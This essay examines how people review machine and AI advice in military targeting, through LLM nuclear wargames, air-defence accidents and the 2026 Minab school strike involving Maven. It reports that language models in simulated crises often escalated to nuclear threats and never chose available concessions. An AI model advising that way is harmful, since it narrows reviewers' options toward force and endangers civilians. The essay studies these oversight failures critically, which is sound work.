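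A staff can easily check whether a stated view or a deadline changes the model's advice. One officer submits the file with the colonel's view, another with the opposite view, and a third with no view and no deadline. If the three answers differ, the wording is affecting the advice, which then deserves less trust. If they agree, they may still all be wrong, because the file and the model are the same each time. Manson mentions another safeguard, having the AI check itself before it answers. This may catch a slip such as a wrong date, but it is not an independent check if the second pass relies on the same file and training.

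### From simulated leader to reviewed adviser

Payne's models played the leader, whereas in a real headquarters a model would advise people who can reject its advice. The simulation therefore cannot show how often bad advice would lead to a bad decision. It also does not compare the models with people, since no humans played the same games. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have faced few crises like these, and they knew that real people would die.

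The rules may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and a nuclear threat on the last turn could win it. A model trained on stories, strategy books and accounts of games may have treated the task as a game to win. Human players also take risks in wargames that they would not take in real life, so a fair test would compare the models with experienced officers playing the same scenarios under the same rules.

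A staff would hardly overlook a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, but it might well overlook an option that the model never suggested. If a model proposes three plans that all involve more force, officers can compare them carefully and choose the mildest without noticing that a small concession might have ended the crisis. This would be an error of omission, so when officers review a model's advice, the eight unused concessions are more worrying than the few cases of all-out war. The evidence is indirect, because Payne asked each model to choose an action rather than list the alternatives. A model that never chooses to concede might still mention the option when asked, which would be easy to test.

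Review also takes time, and Maven includes language models partly to save time. CSIS cites an anonymous official from the imagery agency who credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. In Manson's book, according to Kraus, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm's detections in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting a box around a tank that quickly may be reasonable if the image is clear, but a plan or an assessment of the enemy's intentions takes longer to read and even longer to check.

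### Where machines and mixed teams did well

In the Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, people and software each planned how to strike the same set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which summarises a Breaking Defense report, says that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was about 400 times faster per plan, but not all of its plans would have worked.

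Major General Robert Claude, who helped present the results, told reporters that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Some plans needed only a small addition to become workable, which a planner could make much faster than writing a new plan. But if each check took two minutes, checking ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. Planners would save more time if they could stop at the first workable plan. The time saved also depends on how many of the human plans would have passed the same check.

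Exercises with image recognition have brought similar claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the 18th Airborne Corps, said after one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises that AI had cut some decisions from as long as five hours to one and improved accuracy. The exercise is more relevant than a test of software alone because people and software worked together. But the claim is the judgment of the officer who led the effort, and it concerns practice targets in a simulated fight.

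Whitworth's keynote gives a more precise result for a more routine task. His agency's maritime office uses software to sort 1,100 navigation messages a day, and it now makes 35 percent fewer data-entry errors and spends about 65 percent less time on processing. The messages have a fairly standard form, and someone can check an entry against the original text. Much of the paperwork around targeting is similar, and an AI system could reduce errors there even if nobody should trust it to infer an enemy's intentions.

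In 2021, during the American withdrawal, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would still be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is the boldest claim for image recognition, and it is plausible, since software might have detected a person or an object that the crew missed. But the software might also have labelled the car as a threat and made the crew more certain. If the military kept the video, it could test the claim by running Maven's algorithms of that time on it. It would also have to run them on video from strikes that hit the right target, to see how many of those strikes the software would have wrongly prevented.

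## Official inquiries into earlier air-defence and missile-warning errors

The military kept recordings of a few older accidents, so investigators could compare the equipment's data with what people said they had seen. The fullest comparison concerns the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Its tapes recorded each aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second, as well as the buttons that many of the operators pressed. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these data with the crew's testimony.

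### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's crew could query an approaching aircraft by radio, and its transponder would answer with a code, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). Any aircraft can send a "Mode III" code, but Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send a "Mode II" code, which the crew associated with military aircraft. The table gives distances from the ship in nautical miles.

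| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 fighter, and another operator tags the aircraft "F-14" |
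| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain from about 15 miles |
| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
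| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. Several operators later recall an altitude of 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The F-14 label probably began with a real signal. The identification supervisor queried the aircraft using a separate indicator that picked up replies from a set distance. He had to adjust that distance by hand as the aircraft moved, but he left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty's team concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the reply to the ship. The supervisor attached the code to the airliner, although Aegis, which matches replies to tracks automatically, did not.

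After an operator typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen, the error was harder to see. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the entry formed a "positive, authoritative identification". The display now matched the spoken reports, although the label had probably come from those same reports.

No comparable signal explained the altitude error, since the airliner climbed throughout. The four large screens in front of the captain, William Rogers, could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his readout, and he had set his large screen for the fight with the gunboats. His main adviser on air threats had the number in front of him but passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

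The reports came mainly from one enlisted operator, the tactical information coordinator. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed for simpler explanations. The coordinator might have read out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or he might have confused the two numbers on his readout. A recording of his words could have helped settle the question, but the inquiry's list of taped channels does not include the internal circuit he was using. Scenario fulfillment is therefore a plausible hypothesis, though later accounts often treat it as the finding.

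Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, the captain received the same mistake from four people, much as the fusion software in the launcher example counted one image twice.

Some of the numbers the crew remembered were real but came from the wrong moment. One air controller recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The tapes show it at that altitude about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell. The ship's report that evening put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending before the ship fired. Crowe also said in his first public statement that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times'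 *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. All three claims were wrong. Without the tapes, the crew's mistaken account might have remained the official one.

### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent towards the ship might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe added that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers, the captain, would have had to treat it the same way. However, Crowe assessed the errors one at a time, while Rogers heard them together, within about three minutes and 40 seconds of learning of a possible threat.

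Several of the 16 reasons Rogers gave investigators for firing would also have been true of an airliner. The aircraft was heading towards the ship, as an airliner following the airway could have been, because the ship was about a mile from the airway's centre line. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but an airline pilot who had just taken off would have been busy talking to air traffic control and probably not listening to the distress frequency. The ship detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, which Rogers accepted as consistent with an F-14 flying with its radar off. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely from an F-14 and an airliner does not change the odds between them, however much of it there is.

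The usual traffic at Bandar Abbas also made an airliner more likely than a fighter. The Department of Defense inquiry lists ten civilian flights from the airport on 3 July, though some share a flight number and departure time, so there may have been only six departures. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the airport over the previous eight days. But other fighters flew from there as well, and Iranian jets had taken off during a battle with the US Navy in April, so an airliner was less likely that morning than the timetable implies.

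The crew consulted the timetable for commercial flights. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 9:50 but took off at 10:17. On three of the previous four days, the F-14 patrol had begun at 10:30, so the delay moved the airliner's departure close to the time when the crew had reason to expect a fighter.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft no threat because of its course relative to his ship, the absence of radar emissions, precedent and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled evaluating it as a pilgrimage flight. The inquiry's timeline lists no message that passed these judgments to Rogers, who had taken tactical control of Sides minutes earlier. The frigate's crew were not necessarily better at identifying aircraft, since the airliner was not flying towards them and they were not fighting gunboats.

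### The claim that Aegis had identified an airliner

Writers on AI often cite the Vincennes incident as a case of people rejecting a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues, for example, use it to illustrate the harm of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

According to the inquiry, people entered both of the track's labels, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was still a matter for human judgment. Aegis held measurements that fitted an airliner, including a steady climb, a Mode III code and a position inside a 20-mile-wide airway. But Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III codes and sometimes followed commercial routes, so these measurements were not enough to identify the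 aircraft.

The claim has some basis, because Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system, but the crew had no recommendation to reject. The captain relied on spoken reports, his air adviser did not check the altitude when he heard of a descent, and other operators misread or misremembered it. Crowe's remedy was to change the display so that the large screen would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending and commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. If the crew had distrusted a correct identification, designers would instead have needed to build trust in the system. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

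The tapes also show that in the last minute before launch, the officer coordinating the ship's air defence pressed the wrong button five times, and each time the system prompted him to select a weapon. Crist described him as inexperienced and qualified only through training on the job. While working through the menu, he had little attention left for checking what the aircraft was doing.

### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles in 2003

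During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake by acting on the machine's wrong classification. Just before midnight on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the system displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar.

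Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using rules about their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the rules on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado satisfied them. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. As in the launcher example, someone had chosen the thresholds long before the crew saw a symbol on the screen.

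The battery's crew queried the Tornado and received no answer. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of IFF code, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and could not have known anything was wrong. This was the kind of hidden failure Bainbridge had warned about. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing the cockpit warning and testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off.

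The board listed the lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped if only the encrypted mode had failed. If the whole transponder had lost power, however, they would have added no protection, because both modes relied on the same power supply and the transponder would have answered neither query.

The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning without its normal links to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew reached their battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board considered that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

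The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the symbol on the screen indicated a missile coming straight at them, and if that had been correct, they could have been killed while they waited.

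The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down in April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, published an unclassified summary of its review of the Patriot's performance, but the full report is secret. According to the summary, the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not include which features led to the mistake or how long the crew had to decide.

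The panel's report describes the conditions in which both crews worked. Encrypted IFF performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share their data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic. The panel accepted that a heavy missile attack would require this, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

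These totals show why a missing transponder reply was weak evidence of an enemy. If one sortie in 100 had flown with a transponder that did not answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly sorties for nine ballistic missiles, or about 46 to one. The flight-path rules therefore had to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft reliably, which broad rules could not do.

The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But the case for automation remained strong. Patriots successfully engaged at least eight, and probably all, of the nine missiles, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The panel also expected that operators in later wars would face missiles and aircraft at the same time, and would have to make more judgments without having more time.

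### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

In three cases from the Cold War, people correctly doubted a warning system. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data for simulating an attack had got into the live system. Officers contacted the stations that operated the warning satellites and radars, and none had detected a launch.

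On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing for no apparent reason. NORAD's own screens and the sensors showed none. A failed chip had corrupted the messages that NORAD's computer sent to the other command posts. The same fault caused another false warning three days later.

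The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, investigated these failures in 1981. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, describes a computer upgrade that had begun in 1966 and was still unfinished after delays and rising costs. In testimony four years later, GAO attributed the false warnings to a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, and said the repairs, including a separate test facility, cost more than $16 million. It also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The officers' doubts prevented a disaster, but only after the military had begun to respond. In June 1980, for example, bomber crews had started their engines.

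In both American cases, the satellites and radars worked normally, and the errors entered later, in the computers or the messages. The officers had access to information from before the fault, which gave them an independent check in the sense used earlier, and the check took only minutes. A second screen fed by the same faulty messages would have shown the same attack.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radars could not confirm or refute the launches until any missiles rose above the horizon, which would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. The accepted explanation is that the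 satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov reasoned, in effect, that a warning of five missiles was quite possible if the system was faulty but very unlikely if the United States was starting a nuclear war, so the small number was evidence of an error. But he could not verify his assumption about American plans, and he admitted afterwards that he had been far from certain. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later, and memories can change much sooner than that, as the Vincennes crew's did within hours.

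### Expectation, delay and the source of the check

| Case | What the equipment indicated | What people did | What could correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, plus a stray military code on a separate indicator | Labelled it an F-14, reported a descent and fired | The altitude readout and the judgment of USS Sides |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Fired | A wider air picture, or waiting |
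| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Fired | Not public |
| NORAD, 1979 | A large missile attack | Checked the sensors | Satellite and radar stations |
| Strategic Air Command, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Compared displays and checked the sensors | NORAD's own screens and the sensor stations |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles | Reported a false alarm | His knowledge of the system and of likely attacks, later ground radar |

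Petrov and the Vincennes crew both interpreted their equipment according to what they expected. Petrov disbelieved his screen because he expected a larger attack. The Vincennes crew, warned of Iranian action over the Fourth of July weekend, expected an F-14 and came to believe the aircraft was diving, though Aegis never recorded a dive. An instruction to use human judgment would have applied to both cases. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had better grounds for their judgment because they checked their doubts against data that the fault had not affected. The Vincennes crew could have made a similar check by reading the aircraft's altitude on a console.

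Waiting also had different consequences. When NORAD officers were unsure, they normally kept checking, and a nuclear launch required the president's decision. The Vincennes had orders not to "absorb a first attack", and Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came." A reviewer who has to prove within a minute that a target is harmless will approve many more wrong engagements than one who can refuse because the evidence is incomplete.

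No single rule about trusting machines would have worked in all six cases. A crew that relied only on Aegis data might have spared Flight 655. The Patriot crews relied on their computer and killed three allied airmen, and officers who believed the missile warnings could have helped to start a nuclear war. A rule of doubting every alarm would have protected the Tornado, but Patriot crews who applied it to the nine ballistic missiles might have let some through. Calibrated reliance would have required each crew to know which part of its system was weak at that moment. The Patriot crews might have known that IFF was weak, since it had already failed in exercises, but the Tornado's navigator had no way to learn that his transponder was not working.

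### What accident inquiries leave out

Six cases are too few to estimate how often people catch a machine's errors. These six are also unusual because they came to light through deaths in three cases and near-catastrophe in the other three. In the month before the Vincennes incident, US forces in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military planes and two commercial flights. Some of the US crews may also have misread an altitude or trusted a stray code, but nobody examined their tapes because nothing had happened. Investigators would need such uneventful cases to find out whether the mistakes they identified were rare or routine.

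The error rate also depends on which total the losses are divided by, and someone defending the system would naturally choose the number of sorties. The two aircraft lost to Patriots amount to about one in 20,000 coalition sorties. But if the crews fired only at these two aircraft and the nine ballistic missiles, 18 percent of their targets were friendly.

Official inquiries also have their own purposes. Fogarty had to consider whether anyone had been negligent, and found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He could have done so even if that information was very poor and the review process failed to correct it. The officers who wrote and endorsed the report belonged to the armed forces under investigation. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, although the Department of Defense inquiry records that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the battle.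 The team asked for the airliner's flight recorder through diplomatic channels but did not have it. The tapes are also incomplete. Data from the displays used by the captain and his two closest advisers could not be recovered, so the inquiry can show what information was available to them but not what was on their screens.

The software in these cases was also much simpler than Maven. Patriot classified objects by written rules, so the British board could examine the criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A model trained on examples contains no such rules. After a future accident, investigators could instead run the recorded images through the same version of the model, changing one feature at a time to find what caused the label, if someone had kept both the images and that version.

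## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. In March, the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that the building was on a US target list and that US forces may have mistaken it for a military site.

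The Pentagon began an investigation that month but has not published the findings. Outsiders can follow the site's history in commercial satellite images, but nearly everything they know about the decision comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express, and *Провал розвідки і технологій* in the Ukrainian magazine Focus all rely on that investigation, so they do not independently confirm it.

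### How many people died

None of the counts below comes from the US military. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) and the Washington Post repeat early totals from Iranian state media. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), cites a later one. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, gives its own figure in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* repeats a breakdown by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who has tried to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

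| Who gives the figure | When (2026) | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 4 March | 165 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 11 March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Bloomberg | June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | July | 182 | 168 |
| Press TV | July | 168 | No separate figure |
| Amnesty International | By July | 156 | 120 |
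| Bloomberg | Autumn | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Thomas Massie | Undated | At least 156 | At least 120 |

Press TV reported 168 deaths in total, while the figures CNN cited put the number of children killed at 168, so someone may have confused the two. Massie lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. These add up to 156, Amnesty's total, which suggests a common source. Amnesty and Bloomberg's later report both put the deaths at a little over 150, about 120 of them children.

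### A military record for a civilian building

Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes other visible changes. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and someone painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had a public website, according to Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026).

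*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by the Los Angeles Times, reports that a U.S. intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The whole account comes from anonymous sources.

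The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the database had "long-standing deficiencies". A more automated replacement, MARS, already runs alongside it but is years behind schedule. Bloomberg reporters saw a non-public targeting manual, revised in April 2026, that still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

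According to the same manual, MIDB is the national database for no-strike lists as well as target lists. This weakens the protection that software seems to offer by checking every nominated target against a list of schools and hospitals. If the building's only entry described an IRGC facility, the check would probably have found no conflict, because both lists would have relied on the same mistaken entry.

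Old images explain only part of the error. The Los Angeles Times cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had stood for at least three years by then, and the analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, so the images were probably recent enough to raise doubt. But a walled building beside a naval base can look like part of the base to someone who has already read that it is.

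The strikes also hit a neighbouring clinic, which NPR's images show inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it in 2022 or 2023. If the analyst's remark had reached MIDB in 2019, it might have protected the school, but it could not have recorded the clinic's later separation from the base. A database of this kind needs regular checks of each site.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB, passed the entry to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters in charge of the campaign. People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the agency's "target coding" still labelled the school as military. Centcom officers then prepared the strike coordinates.

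### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The targets were reviewed before the attack, but also in a hurry. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left even less time.

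*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for such a site, based on interviews with former military leaders. The IRGC base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that analysts choose in advance and keep on a list the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check each target again. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

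According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the proposed target. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Focus reports that an official involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg they had been sure of their intelligence and that Minab had shown they should never be too sure. If the reviewers all started from the same record, their number is less reassuring than it would normally be, because each repeated the mistake of the one before, like the three officers in the earlier example who looked at the same display.

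US doctrine also provides for optional "target vetting", in which officials review new images and disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom did vet targets before the operations. Vetting could still have missed the dispute about the school, because the analyst's doubt was recorded in a tool that the official database could not access.

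In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed to be verified again. Three sources said senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school. Citing the same report, Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and high-threat targets first and left fixed sites until later.

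That order of work is easy to defend, because a missile launcher may move within the hour, whereas a building will be in the same place next year. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, and an analyst who checks only the location will miss the change.

The time available was probably too short to bring every record up to date. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the United States set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. A quick search for signs of civilian use is a much smaller job. If comparing one site with a recent image and a public map takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about 17 hours each for ten people. The schedule would have allowed this if a commander had assigned ten people to it and given them information from outside MIDB.

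### What staff expected Maven to do

Bloomberg's central claim about AI, as relayed by Hindustan Times, is that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on it, especially on Maven, which they expected to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The claim comes from officials involved in the inquiry.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, people involved in the Minab strike left a check to software that did not perform it. The school's military label came from an old database entry, and there is no report that an image model classified the building. If a model had mistaken the school for a barracks, its developers could have tested it on more schools and retrained it. Had a system picked the target itself, investigators would look for the fault in the rules or model it used.

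In the terms used earlier, this is an error of omission. The effect of the mistaken belief can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose that one old record in ten is wrong, so the odds that a given record is wrong are 1 to 9. If a system flags 80 percent of wrong records and no correct ones, the absence of a flag multiplies those odds by 0.2:

1/9 × 0.2 = 1/45

The risk falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the system does not check records for age or consistency, it will never raise a flag, and the risk stays at 10 percent. An officer who wrongly believes the system makes these checks will underestimate the risk by a factor of almost five, even if the rest of the officer's reasoning is sound.

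Bloomberg's claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that reliance on AI was a cause of the strike. Some people at Centcom may have had this expectation without having handled the Minab target. Reliance on AI would be a cause only if those who did handle it skipped a check because they trusted Maven, and they might have skipped the same check with a paper file.

Accounts also differ on how far AI shaped the target list. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told the British broadcaster Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists. These statements are compatible if "suggested" means that software retrieved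 and ranked sites analysts had listed years before.

Maven's publicly described work in the campaign included tasks that follow target selection. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a speech in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed weapons and directions of attack. A system can do all of this correctly even when the target is a building that should not be attacked. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said humans kept final authority over what to hit and when, and the published accounts don't contradict him.

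### Palantir's answer and its new tools

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data Maven uses or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Its claim about the data is hard to dispute, because the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database. Its denial of responsibility is also compatible with Bloomberg's account, because if Maven was never meant to find deficiencies in the intelligence, the staff who expected it to do so misunderstood its purpose.

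Somebody still has to explain how they came to be wrong. Maven's users still had no formal training, and a display that combines so many sources could easily give the impression that someone has compared them. Palantir designs the display, and the Pentagon decides who may use it and what they must know first. Either could have told users plainly that Maven does not check the age of a record. It is not publicly known whether either did.

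After the attack became known, Palantir built tools to fill this gap. A source told Bloomberg that the tools recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The work suggests that such a check was technically possible and that Maven's earlier checks, if any, were inadequate. It is weaker evidence that the new tools would have saved the school, because a program that read only MIDB would have found a consistent entry for an IRGC facility. It would have needed the 2019 remark, a recent image or a public source to find the mistake.

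Some targeting experts have proposed checking targets automatically against public sites such as Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines. This could save much of the 167 hours of work in the example above. If the check wrongly flagged 5 percent of 1,000 sound targets, people would have to review about 50 false alarms, plus any real mistakes. At ten minutes each, this would take one person between eight and nine hours. But the check could miss a school that was not on the map. If staff treated every unflagged target as safe to strike, they would be relying on the new tool as some of them reportedly relied on Maven.

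### People, time and staff cuts

Less than three weeks after the strike, before the Pentagon's investigators had submitted their report, former officials were objecting to the idea that AI was to blame. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists, saying they had missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because software can take in far more information than people can, and that a simple internet search might have prevented the disaster. He notes that Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses.

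Albergotti's account is persuasive about where the error began but less so about how it survived the final reviews, because most of it describes what normally happens rather than what happened at Minab. Software could have found the school, but that is not evidence that anyone had set it to do so. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in the same article about "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". He was concerned about future systems, but Bloomberg later reported a similar problem with this one.

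The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) also puts the responsibility on the institution. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* compares Minab with the 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The comparison shows that American forces made terrible targeting mistakes before Maven's current version existed, but it cannot show whether Maven made this one more likely.

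Another possible explanation is that the government had cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon had assigned around 200 people to this work, about 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that Congress had written into law in 2022. SAN cites ProPublica's report that the Trump administration eliminated around 90 percent of the mission. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts. Officials told Bloomberg that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

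In the earlier example, ten people needed 17 hours each to look at 1,000 sites, which would take one person about a week of nonstop work. The cuts may therefore have removed the group most likely to make such a check, although a full team might not have examined every target or looked beyond the database.
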